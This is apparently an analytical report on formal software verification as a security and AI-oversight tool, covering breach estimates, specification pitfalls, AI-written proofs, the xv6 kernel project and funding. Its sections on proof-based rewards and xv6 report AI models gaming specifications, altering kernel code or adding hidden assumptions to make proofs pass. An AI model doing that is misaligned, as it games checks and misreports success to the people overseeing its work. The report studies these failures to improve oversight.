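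Attackers can also log in with a stolen password or persuade an employee to let them in. Most of the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result concerns problems like these. The agency tells organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, protect administrators' accounts, replace passwords with passkeys, keep tested backups and watch for intruders. Haigh admits that none of this is new. An organisation that has ignored such advice for years would probably gain more from following it than from installing a verified kernel.

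### Memory-safe languages and faster patching

Google's experience with Android is the strongest argument for an alternative that takes less work than verification. Since 2019, its engineers have written more and more new Android code in memory-safe languages, including Rust, without rewriting all the existing code. Android's memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 per cent, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share then fell below 20 per cent.

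Google estimates that its Rust code has about a thousandth as many memory flaws per line as its C and C++ code. Its engineers also reversed Rust changes only a quarter as often and spent 25 per cent less time reviewing them, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Verification, by contrast, has usually added work so far, though AI is now reducing the amount.

The same figures imply that the number of other flaws found rose from about 70 in 2019 (if 223 memory-safety flaws were 76 per cent of the total) to around 150 in 2024 (if just under 50 were 24 per cent). Perhaps people looked harder for them, but memory-safe languages had not eliminated them. The text-message flaw that GPT-6 Astra found is one of these other flaws, and proofs could in principle address many of them.

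Old code is a problem for both approaches. One option is CHERI, which enforces memory safety in the processor. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis) describes how CHERI limits a flaw that an AI found in an existing operating system. But CHERI works only on computers with processors that support it.

Another approach is to rewrite the most exposed code. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, chose to do this for a part of Linux that reads data from cameras. Developers fixed a memory flaw there in 2008, but a similar one turned up in the same code sixteen years later, and attackers used it to unlock phones. The company rewrites the code in Rust, checks that the new version behaves like the old one, and then tries to prove that this kind of bug is gone. Most of the improvement probably comes from the rewrite in Rust. The proof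 adds the most where programmers have to switch off some of Rust's checks, or where the important property isn't memory safety.

Faster patching competes with both. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* adds that the typical time to fix one has increased from 32 days, while the NCSC now wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours. Automatic patching could close much of that gap without anyone having to prove that software is correct. But it can't fix a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and GPT-6 Astra found several of those. It is also hard to use on a pump or an aircraft that operators can't easily stop for an update.

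### What proof would add, in breaches

A rough calculation can show how much benefit proof would add beyond these alternatives. Verizon's annual report covers more than 22,000 data breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. *2026 Verizon DBIR* (Underhill, 2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31 per cent of them and by abusing login credentials in 13 per cent. The other 56 per cent began in other ways, such as deception. Verified software would prevent few of the breaches outside the 31 per cent.

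The data do not show how many of the exploited vulnerabilities memory safety or proof would have removed, so the calculation needs several assumptions:

1. Memory flaws make up 20, 50 or 76 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. The low and high figures come from Android in 2025 and 2019, but those count flaws that people found in phone software, and attackers may use a different mix against companies.
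2. Memory-safe languages remove all memory flaws.
3. Full verification removes 80 per cent of the remaining vulnerabilities. The other 20 per cent lie in the trusted base or in properties that nobody thought to specify. This figure is a guess.
4. Faster patching would prevent half of the breaches that memory safety leaves. This is also a guess.
5. Half of the attackers whom verified software stops find another way in. This is a guess too.
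6. Organisations replace all of the vulnerable software.

Of every 100 breaches, 31 began with a vulnerability. In the middle case, memory flaws account for half of these, and memory-safe languages prevent all 15.5. Verification could prevent 80 per cent of the other 15.5, or 12.4, but faster patching would have prevented half of those anyway, leaving 6.2. If half of the attackers behind those 6.2 then get in by another route, verification prevents 3.1 breaches in every 100.

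| Assumed share of memory flaws | Prevented by memory safety | Further breaches proof could prevent | After faster patching | After attackers switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 15.5 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 76% | 23.6 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

*Breaches per 100. The column for memory safety does not allow for attackers who switch to another route.*

The sixth assumption is by far the most generous. If verified programs replaced only a tenth of the vulnerable software, and attackers exploited all of it equally, the middle figure would fall from 3.1 breaches prevented in every 100 to about 0.3, or roughly 70 of the 22,000 breaches in Verizon's data. But attackers exploit some programs more than others, so engineers could prevent more breaches by replacing the most exploited programs first. Regulation may also help with adoption. June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation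 reports in her summit abstract that a draft European security standard for operating systems now includes formal verification, which it had previously left out.

More capable AI attackers would probably raise the estimate. Verizon's data predate the latest models, as Verizon (2026) acknowledges, but the share of breaches that began with a vulnerability had already risen from 20 to 31 per cent in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers mostly blame slow patching for the rise but expect new AI models to make matters worse. If the share reached 50 per cent and nothing else changed, proof would prevent 5 breaches in 100 in the middle case, still assuming full replacement. If AI made unknown flaws easy to find, patching would also help less than assumed. But AI could also make deception easier, and proofs would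 not prevent that.

Counting breaches also gives a stolen customer list the same weight as a hijacked helicopter. Fisher and colleagues argue that most software doesn't need verification and that engineers should focus on components that can protect the rest, such as kernels, compilers and cryptography. In HACMS, verifying part of the software was enough to stop an intruder who fully controlled another part from reaching the flight controls. For ordinary office systems, memory-safe languages and prompt patching would probably deliver most of the benefit at lower cost. The case for proof is much stronger for systems like water pumps, aircraft and medical devices, where one successful attack can kill people and operators can't count on patching in time.

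## Whether proofs help people audit AI systems they mostly trust

Verified software protects people from attackers, but proofs could also help them check the work of their own AI systems. If alignment is moderately hard, models will usually do what people ask, but sometimes they will cut corners, write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, or make mistakes that nobody has time to find. Suppose an AI agent delivers 1,000 small programs a week and ten contain a hidden shortcut. A reviewer who has time to read 100 at random will come across about one of the ten.

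### What the reviewer reads

With a proof, the reviewer can read the specification instead of the program. The people who need the program first agree on a specification of what it must do. The AI then writes the program and the proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects the result. Another routine confirms that the AI hasn't altered the specification or assumed what it was supposed to prove.

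AI systems can now do much of the work of writing and verifying programs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs proved to meet them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, but on only 27 per cent in Lean. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) set AI agents the harder test of writing and verifying whole software projects in Lean. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5 and had 90 minutes per project, completed all the required proofs for 27 of 43 projects.

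That agent's median project had 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof. The reviewer can ignore the proof but may still have a long specification to read. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median specification length of 16 lines for a collection of mostly textbook programs and 117 lines for changes to real Python projects. The *Vero* projects have 63 specifications on average, so reading the specifications might take as long as reading the code.

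Proofs more clearly save reviewers work when the code changes more often than its purpose. If an AI rewrites a routine fifty times to make it faster, the reviewer reads the specification once, and the proof checker verifies all fifty versions against it.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, and someone specifies only that the output must be in order. If b is the output, the specification is:

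b[i] ≤ b[j] whenever i < j.

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement that the output be in order, because an empty list has no two items that could be in the wrong order. The checker would correctly accept a proof of this. It would also accept a proof for a program that turns every list into [5, 5].

The missing clause is that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If a is the input, then:

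count(v, b) = count(v, a) for every number v.

For the input [3, 1, 2, 1], the output must now contain two 1s, one 2 and one 3. A proof of both clauses rules out a program that loses, invents or changes an item. If the second clause required only the same values, and not the same number of each, it would allow [1, 2, 3], which drops one of the 1s. With both clauses, the only possible answer is [1, 1, 2, 3]. Any list of numbers has only one possible answer, because the smallest value has to come first, as many times as it appears in the input, followed by the next smallest, and so on.

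A program that meets the specification could still take a year to sort a long list, or send a copy of the list to a stranger. If the company adapts the program to sort customers by surname, the specification doesn't determine which of two customers called Smith comes first. One ordinary test would have exposed the program that returns an empty list, so it's worth running a few tests even on a program with a proof.

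### How well people judge specifications

Experts also overlook missing clauses. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research describes a specification for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only items that appear in both lists, with no item repeated in the result. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but it didn't require the result to include all the shared items, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

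An automated check found the gap. It changes the output in a correct input-output pair and tests whether the specification still accepts the pair. For the sorting program, it might replace [1, 1, 2, 3] with an empty list. The first specification would accept the empty list, which shows that it is missing a requirement. How well the check works depends on the changes it tries, and Lahiri wants them to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

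Non-experts do much worse. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid and asked them whether every plan that followed the rules would win. With three answers to choose from, they were right 45 per cent of the time. They also leaned towards approval. When the rules allowed the robot to lose, they gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

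Only 13 of the 62 said they were familiar with formal methods, and rules about events over time are harder to follow than rules about sorting. Even so, the experiment is a serious problem for the idea that anyone can audit an AI by reading a short specification. Training helps, but someone with that training still has to read the specification. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one of the researchers, who knew Lean well, read all 300 problems in a test set. The review found confirmed errors in 21 of them, and an attempted proof exposed an error in one more. In nine cases, the project already had a valid proof, but the specification it proved was wrong.

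Proofs can expose some errors that reviewers miss. Ye and colleagues let AI agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradicted each other. These proofs and a similar check on the reference programs revealed several mistakes that manual review had missed. But such proofs can't detect a specification that is too weak, because many programs can satisfy it.

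### Letting AI write the specification

If specifications are hard to write, people will want AI to write them. Lahiri calls this task intent formalisation, which means turning what someone wants into statements a machine can check. His example is a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. Some users want [1, 2, 3, 4], while others want to drop every repeated number and keep [1, 3, 4]. A formal statement has to specify one of these results, but only the user knows which one they meant.

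One system Lahiri describes, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is correct. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used benchmark problems. TiCoder uses tests rather than proofs, so the improvement came from clarifying the request and did not need formal verification. He says researchers still don't know how to do this well for large programs, changes to existing code, or concurrent software.

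An AI that sees the program while it writes the specification may simply describe what the program does. In an example from *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 saw only a program that computes 2n(n − 1) + 1, and it wrote a specification requiring the answer to equal that formula. The formula happened to be right, but a wrong program would also satisfy a specification copied from it.

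To see how often this happens, Wang and colleagues gave three models 903 faulty programs and their written requirements, without telling the models that anything was wrong. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs, although the researchers couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications. GPT-5.5's specifications let 33 faulty programs pass verification. In 27 of these cases, the specification repeated the program's error, and in the other six it was too weak to catch the error.

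Passing was still evidence that a program was correct. About 4 per cent of the faulty programs passed with GPT-5.5's specifications, compared with 25 per cent of the 500 correct ones. If 90 per cent of an AI's programs are correct, these rates imply that about 98 per cent of those that pass are correct. But three quarters of the correct programs would fail, and someone would have to check them another way. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the best current systems may do better.

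Low scores in this field can also reflect weak proving rather than bad specifications. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, found that between 1 and 28 per cent of AI-written specifications passed their checks, depending on the model. But when they ran the first part of those checks on expert-written specifications, the best AI prover could confirm only 30 per cent.

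### Rewarding proofs instead of tests

AI developers often train coding models by rewarding programs that pass tests. A model can earn this reward by memorising the right answers for the tested inputs, even if its program gets others wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that a proof makes a better reward because it covers every input. That is clearly true of the sorting program with both clauses, since memorising answers would not be enough to earn the reward.

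With only the first clause, training would reward returning the empty list. Max Tan, a student of Tegmark's at MIT, ran into this problem in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). He trained a model on Dafny tasks, and its average reward on new tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58. But one task's specification required only a non-negative answer, and the model returned zero. Another specification included a function that computed the answer, so the model called that function.

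Tan looked closely at only five tasks, so his results don't show how common this was. He then used an AI to screen a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept 1,149, removing those whose specifications were unfaithful, gave away the answer or made the task too easy. The average reward on the remaining tasks peaked at 0.25 and later fell to 0.10.

Models can also pass verification by changing what they were asked to prove. *LiveFMBench* (2026) describes a model that had to prove that every element of an array was zero. It changed the statement to allow a one as well, and verification succeeded. A model that writes its own specification can write one that requires nothing. *SpecRL* (2026) gives these empty specifications no reward, because otherwise they could score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification.

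Ma and colleagues avoid both problems by fixing the specification in advance and penalising any change to it. A complete proof scores between 2 and 3 points, and a partial proof obtained without cheating scores between 0 and 1. A program that passes only because the model altered the specification scores below zero, and one that relies on a forbidden assumption scores −2 or less. After training with this reward, their model wrote verified programs for 93.5 per cent of new Dafny tasks, up from 66 per cent. They didn't train a comparison model on tests, so they haven't measured whether proofs are harder to game than tests.

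They also asked the model to repair real Python projects and to prove that a simplified version of each repair was correct. At best, 88 per cent of the proofs succeeded, but only 72.5 per cent of the repairs passed the projects' hidden tests. The proofs covered only the simplified versions, so the tests were still needed to check the repairs themselves.

Strong models try to cheat even when the specification is fixed. In *Vero*, graders rejected the best agent's attempts as cheating on roughly 2 per cent of all specifications, or 14 per cent of those it failed to prove. An AI judge helped make these decisions, so some may be wrong. A fixed specification with no gaps is probably still harder to game than a set of tests. But if the specification has gaps, training will find them much more thoroughly than a human reviewer would.

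### Evidence for people who can't inspect the AI

A company may have good reasons to trust its AI that it can't share with others. For example, a hospital might buy an infusion pump that runs software written by an AI. The supplier may have worked with that AI for years, but the hospital hasn't, and an obedient AI could still help a dishonest supplier. With a proof that the software never exceeds the dose limit, the hospital could check this for itself without trusting the supplier or its AI.

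A regulator that has to approve the pump is in the same position, and so are two rival banks that want to share a payment program but won't show each other their AI systems. Easy alignment doesn't solve their problem, because they lack evidence about somebody else's system.

Ammann's thesis for ARIA points out that a proof is useful only to the extent that others are willing to act on it. The hospital can run its own proof checker, but like the buyer of a DNA synthesiser in Dickson's example, it can't easily tell whether the proof is about the machine it bought. The supplier could publish a digital fingerprint of the exact program it verified, and a secure chip in the pump could report the fingerprint of the program the pump is running. The hospital would have to trust the chip, and the proof would have to apply to the compiled program.

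Suppliers may also want to keep their code secret. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing why, could in principle convince the hospital that the hidden program passes the checker. The supplier can't hide the specification, because the hospital has to read it to know what has been proved. Ammann thinks existing work on zero-knowledge proofs, secure hardware and software supply chains could help, but that researchers still need to adapt it to the scale of the problem.

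The supplier also has an incentive to choose a weak specification. Hospitals, suppliers and regulators could instead agree on one standard specification for all pumps of the same kind. This would spread the cost of writing it, and people with opposing interests would check it for gaps. This scrutiny may be one of the best reasons to share specifications, because individuals judge them badly.

### Cheaper ways to check

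Most organisations will compare proof with tests, AI reviewers and interpretability tools, all of which usually take less work to apply.

Tests can find problems that a proof doesn't address. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and checked in four ways, none of which was enough alone. Proofs ruled out whole classes of error. Standard tests compared the program's output with known answers, other tests checked that it could communicate with independently written programs, and a final set looked for timing leaks.

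A specification can also be useful without a proof. Lahiri reports that AI-written statements about what a program's output should look like caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection of Java projects. A company could check each list the program sorts against the two sorting clauses and reject any wrong answer. This is nearly as good as a proof for sorting, but less useful for an infusion pump, where rejecting an answer might leave a patient without a dose.

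AI reviewers are easy to use because they don't need a formal specification, but they may not know what the program is supposed to do. In a small experiment that Claude designed, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that AI reviewers' detection rate for planted bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug. They did well when the code contained a clue to the intended rule. In all five reviews of a program that used the wrong interpolation method, the AI criticized something else and declared the program correct. The experiment is weak evidence, but it is plausible that reviewers miss bugs when the code doesn't show what was intended. Wang and colleagues found that having an AI reason through a program in ordinary language predicted correctness better than AI-written formal specifications did. An AI reviewer may therefore be the better choice when nobody has a reliable specification.

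People use interpretability tools to look for deception inside the model. An honest mistake involves no deception, so these tools are unlikely to replace tests or proofs if alignment turns out to be easy.

### Which tasks need a proof

If alignment is easy, an aligned AI can point out the parts of its work that it is unsure about, and other aligned models can review them in good faith. If alignment is moderately hard, training may have taught the AI to take shortcuts in places that tests don't cover and reviewers don't check. If so, passing those tests is weaker evidence than it seems. A proof that the work meets a good specification is equally strong evidence in both cases.

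If alignment turns out to be easy, proof adds the most where an honest AI could still miss a rare but serious error, such as in code exposed to attackers or software with many parts running at once. The latter may fail only when events happen in an unusual order. Proof also helps when a product has to satisfy outsiders, as with the infusion pump.

For routine internal work, proofs are mostly useful if alignment is moderately hard. For example, an AI might write a program that adds up a company's invoices each month. If the AI is honest and competent, a few tests and an AI reviewer should be enough. If it sometimes writes code just to pass the tests, the company gains more from a proof that the program counts every invoice exactly once. Using proofs as a training reward also improves safety mostly in the moderate case, because if alignment is easy, ordinary training already produces models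 that don't cheat.

Whether alignment turns out easy or moderately hard, proofs can't check many AI tasks, because nobody can formally specify what makes a summary of a long document fair or advice on whether to open a new office good. People will have to check such work by other means.

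## Whether capable and cooperative AI would do this work anyway

AI systems wrote the recent proofs about open-source libraries and Signal. If alignment turns out easy, anyone will be able to set such systems to work and trust them to follow instructions. Verified software would then become much cheaper, so a funder might reasonably ask why they should pay for the research now.

### Two opposite effects

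When proofs take less work, everything that goes into them becomes more useful, including specifications, proof checkers, libraries and trained reviewers. A precise specification of a file format is of little use if three specialists need a year to prove that one program meets it. If an AI can write that proof in an afternoon, engineers can apply the specification to dozens of programs.

But cheap AI labour also makes early research easier to replace, which lowers its counterfactual value. If researchers build a tool in 2027 that AI would have built in 2028, they have only brought its benefits forward by a year. As a rough rule:

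counterfactual value = yearly benefit × years gained.

Suppose a tool lets engineers verify ten more programs a year, and verifying each one is worth £1 million. If nobody else would build the tool for six years, building it now is worth £60 million. Suppose instead that AI makes proofs so much easier that engineers use the tool on forty programs a year. Building it now is then worth £40 million if AI would otherwise build it in one year, and £80 million if AI would take two. The value is still £60 million if AI would take a year and a half, because engineers use the tool four times as much for a quarter of the time.

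Well-behaved AI raises the value of work that it makes more useful but can't soon do itself, and lowers the value of work that mainly teaches AI a skill it is about to acquire anyway. This rule doesn't account for price. A funder who waits may get the same tool for a fraction of the cost, so paying for it now makes sense only if having it early is worth the extra money.

### The track that ARIA stopped

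ARIA had to make this choice in 2025, when Dalrymple came to expect that frontier models would soon provide "by default" much of what the agency's machine-learning track was meant to develop. In ARIA's interview, he recalled telling Ammann and the agency's chief technology officer, shortly before applications closed, that he would probably select no team. The technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

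The track's money went into tools instead. Both decisions rested on the forecast that general frontier models would improve, making specialised models unnecessary and good tools more useful. Dalrymple hoped the second effect would reinforce itself, because AI companies could train their models on tasks built with the toolkit, and those models would make the toolkit more useful.

This was one funder's judgement, but later results support the part about specialised models. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, one statement at a time and up to thirty attempts to prove it. The agent proved all 4,257 statements in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. It also proved 217 statements about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier systems,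 most of them built specifically to write proofs, had proved 12 to 48 per cent of their targets, which were mostly easier.

People had already written all of these statements. Iris has also been public for more than ten years, so the model may have seen human proofs of the statements in training. The result shows that a general agent can fill in proofs within a framework that experts designed, but not that it could have designed the framework.

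Specialised work still saves some money. *RAIN* (2026) describes an agent designed for one proof language whose proofs cost 49 per cent less than those of one general coding agent and 17 per cent less than those of another. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports savings of up to 31 per cent from dividing the work among several agents. One price cut by an AI company could match these savings, so they are a weak reason to bring back the cancelled track.

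### Two kernels, seventeen years apart

Operating-system kernels provide the best measure of how much less effort proofs now take. Klein, Andronick and colleagues finished the original proof of seL4 in 2009. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich described how they used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system used for teaching at universities.

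| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines, 165,000 of them written by hand | About 1.6 million lines, mostly written by AI |
| Human effort | 11 person-years on the proof, plus 9 on tools and libraries | 102 days and 6,058 prompts |
| Money | Under $400 per line of code, excluding tools and libraries | Under $3,000 in AI subscriptions, excluding the researchers' time |
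| Not proved | Compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code; use of several processor cores | That programs keep making progress; that one program cannot leak data to another |

The seL4 cost figure comes from *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's creators. The figure includes design and programming as well as proof, and implies a total of up to about $3.5 million, which was already competitive for critical software. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, cites a rule of thumb that conventional certification at a high security level costs $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million for a kernel of this size, and gives less assurance.

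The two xv6 researchers spent less than one person-year, compared with 11 for seL4, even if both worked full time on all 102 days. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to take six person-years, because they could reuse their methods and tools. So AI seems to have cut the human effort by a factor of at least six, even though the xv6 figure includes building a new framework.

The two projects are not equivalent, though. seL4 is a commercial-grade kernel that its designers kept simple in ways that would help the proof. Nobody designed xv6 for verification, and it runs on several cores at once, which makes proofs much harder. The xv6 proof also covers the compiled program and the start-up code, which the 2009 proof assumed were correct. However, Klein and colleagues proved that every call to their kernel eventually finishes, and the xv6 proof includes no comparable result.

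Kaashoek and Zeldovich also built on Iris, which researchers have been improving since 2015, and on the official formal model of the RISC-V processor. Their three months of work would have taken much longer without these. That is evidence for the first effect, because research done before capable AI made the AI more productive. It doesn't show that today's research will matter as much, since AI may soon be able to build tools like Iris itself.

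Counting lines of proof would instead make the xv6 proof look twelve times worse than seL4's, with about 240 lines per line of code against about 20. Heiser had already called the ratio of proof to code meaningless in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), because it ignores how much the specification requires. In the same post, he wrote that he didn't expect anyone to verify a system really like seL4 at much lower cost any time soon. xv6 is a teaching system and may not count as really like seL4, but his prediction already looks doubtful.

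Keeping a proof up to date may be more important for ordinary software, which changes all the time. One change to seL4 affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions that the whole proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. The xv6 agents repaired all the proofs within several hours each time the researchers changed the kernel's code. Changes to the kernel's specification took much longer.

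Smaller projects show a similar fall. According to Inc. Russia, a university researcher and her colleagues built an AI tool that verified Signal's messaging protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had earlier taken three specialists five months. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports that an AI turned a written proof into about 2,000 lines of machine-checked proof for around $140. The paper does not report the cost of human review and correction.

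### What the agents still needed from people

That missing figure is becoming the most important one. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has changed how much work it takes to produce a proof but not, by itself, how much it takes to trust one. In *EconCSLib* (2026), for example, AI systems translated results from 24 economics papers into 986,391 lines of Lean, but people have barely begun to check that the translated statements mean the same as the originals. The project describes this human check as the part that takes the most work.

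The xv6 project avoided most of this work by proving a few final theorems about what the whole system does. For example, if a user types a command to print "hello world" and no error occurs, the system can print nothing else. The proof checker ensures that the thousands of intermediate statements lead to the theorem, so people don't have to read them all. Even so, not counting the hardware model and other libraries, the most general theorem about the kernel depends on 6,660 lines of definitions, which is about the length of the kernel.

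Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that the agents were good at writing proofs but poor at choosing what to reason about. The agents first described the file system in terms of individual disk blocks, and their specifications grew too long and fragile to use. After the researchers made them describe files and directories instead, the agents could finish. Heiser explains why this kind of help matters so much, citing research showing that proof size grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved. Splitting a system into ten equal, independent parts would therefore cut each part's proof to a hundredth of the original size, and the total to a tenth.

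Frontier models show the same weakness in the software projects that Ye and colleagues set. The best agent satisfied 87 per cent of the individual specifications, but most of the rest required it to discover a property shared by many parts of a program and then build reusable results around that property. If AI learns to do this well, it will replace a much larger part of the research.

The agents also needed supervision. When one could not prove that the kernel allocates files correctly, it changed the kernel. The researchers caught this because the agent had no permission to change the official code. On another attempt, an agent added an assumption that would have hidden the difficulty, which turned out to be a real bug. The researchers caught that because an automatic report lists every assumption. They nearly missed a third problem. The theorem that files survive a crash was empty, because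 it assumed that the disk returned to its original state at every restart. An agent had recorded this in a long project document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

An agent that wanted to deceive them could have left the flaw out of the document. The case illustrates Ammann's point that how much AI helps depends on how aligned it is. Low-effort verification therefore depends partly on easy alignment, and much of the saving in effort would disappear if alignment were hard.

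A world where alignment is moderately hard lies between these cases. AI that cuts corners would take longer to replace human researchers, so early work would keep more of its counterfactual value. But it would also produce fewer trustworthy proofs per hour of human review, so each tool would be used less. Which effect is larger depends on how well automatic checks catch the shortcuts. The checks worked fairly well for xv6, though two operating systems experts were also watching.

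### What companies will pay for

AI doesn't do research unless someone pays for it and directs it. Donors and governments needn't pay if people seeking profit or status will do the job well enough without them, and investors have become interested. Axiom, a start-up with about 20 employees at the time, raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to The Indian Express's *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*. Its rival Harmonic has raised $295 million, Inc. Russia reports. &Truth raised $70 million in October 2026, according to Kim (2026) in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*. These sums total several times the £59 million budget of ARIA's programme, although Axiom and Harmonic began with mathematics and still work on it.

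These companies will probably start with customers who lose a lot of money when their own products fail. Harmonic's tool can check chip designs, and Nvidia is among the chipmakers testing it. A chipmaker can't easily repair a design fault after selling a million chips. Apple has verified its cryptographic library but updates it cautiously because the checks take so long. According to Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026), the London start-up Sequent will begin with smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. A thief who finds a bug in a smart contract can empty it within minutes, and the owner usually can't get the money back.

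The incentive is much weaker when someone else suffers the harm. If a flaw in a pump controller lets an attacker cut off a town's water, most of the harm falls on the residents, not the company that wrote the controller. Most buyers are also poor judges of specifications, so a supplier with a weak one can charge as much as a careful competitor. Klein and Andronick, who now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that letting AI write specifications can create a false sense of security.

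Shared infrastructure is also hard to fund, because everyone can use it without paying. Suppose that a good specification for a common file format would cost £500,000 and save each of 100 companies £20,000. The total saving would be £2 million, four times the cost, but no single company would save enough to justify paying for it. Many proof libraries, hardware models and security standards have the same problem, as does the open-source code that much of the internet runs on.

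Private money nevertheless supplies some of it. &Truth is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a public good as well as profit, and it plans to release its basic libraries for anyone to use. Anthropic's security researchers worked with the company Theorem on the 123 verified open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes that effort. Such contributions help, but somebody has to repair the proofs when the libraries change. Ammann says her programme has not yet settled how ARIA's open-source toolkit will be maintained, documented and governed.

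Some of the private money also comes from people with an interest in AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, is backing Sequent, which raised $2.2 million (Dina 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). &Truth says its money came from leaders in AI safety as well as venture capital. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a purely commercial market would have done all of this work anyway.

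Demand could also turn out to be smaller than investors hope. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, told reporters that his firm had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more defects. Wilson sells an alternative to formal verification, but others have also found bugs around verified programs.

Regulation could change who pays for verified software. If the law required it in pumps or medical devices, manufacturers would hire people to produce it, and a donor's contribution would hardly matter. Without such a rule, a donor could pay for an excellent verified controller that nobody buys. Donors probably do the most good before a rule exists, by funding the standards and examples that regulators need to write a sensible one.

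### How long defenders would have to wait

Even if AI will eventually do all of this more cheaply, defenders are vulnerable until then. Models that anyone can download may match GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills by spring 2027. A better proof system in 2029 would come too late for a hospital that attackers shut down in 2027.

AI can speed up some parts of deploying verified software much more than others. Suppose a water company wants a verified pump controller. Agreeing on a specification with suppliers and regulators takes 18 months, the proof takes 12, and certification and installation take 24, for a total of 54 months. If AI cuts the proof to a week, the total is still about 42 months. But if people agree on the specification while they wait for better AI, the company needs only about 24 months once that AI arrives. The early work on the specification therefore cuts 18 months from the time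 the company goes without a verified controller, even though AI would have written the proof anyway.

These figures are invented, but real projects support the point about specifications. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to some 300 changes in the kernel's abstract specification and 200 in a more detailed one, and about half concerned design errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich discarded several days of AI work at a time because they had not understood the problem well enough to state the goal. Three of the hardest parts took three attempts each. Strengthening a specification was the slowest part of their project, because each correction revealed the next problem only after about another hour of proving.

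Verification also needs people who can recognise an empty theorem or a missing requirement, and most people can't do this without years of practice. If funders postpone verification until AI can do it, students will have little reason to learn it, and few people will be able to supervise the AI.

Standards depend on agreement between organisations with different interests. AI can draft a standard in minutes, but it can't decide for a country how much risk a water supply may carry. Installation is also slow, because operators keep pumps and medical devices for years before replacing them. AI can do little to speed this up unless it convinces operators to spend the money sooner.

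AI may still speed up more of the early work than these examples suggest. One xv6 agent was stuck on a difficult design for about two days. The researchers then had two other agents review its plans, and the three passed a new design back and forth about ten times in a few hours. The first agent finished the proof in another two hours. AI can also translate old work. The researchers have already used it to move the whole xv6 proof from one proof language to another, so a funder who backs the wrong language today may lose less than before.

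The timing argument is therefore weakest for proof software that AI could rebuild in weeks, and for programs that few attackers would target. It's stronger for specifications, standards and training. It also supports using current AI on the most exposed code without waiting for ARIA's tools.

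## What the research costs and how much is lost if alignment is easy

Having specifications and trained people early justifies guaranteed-safe AI research only if the benefits outweigh the downsides. The research uses up money and the time of scarce specialists. Its products can also make AI systems slower or less capable, delay the benefits of AI, and help companies build stronger models. The money is spent whether or not alignment is easy, but we lose the most by restricting AI when it would have been trustworthy without the restrictions.

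### ARIA's £59 million

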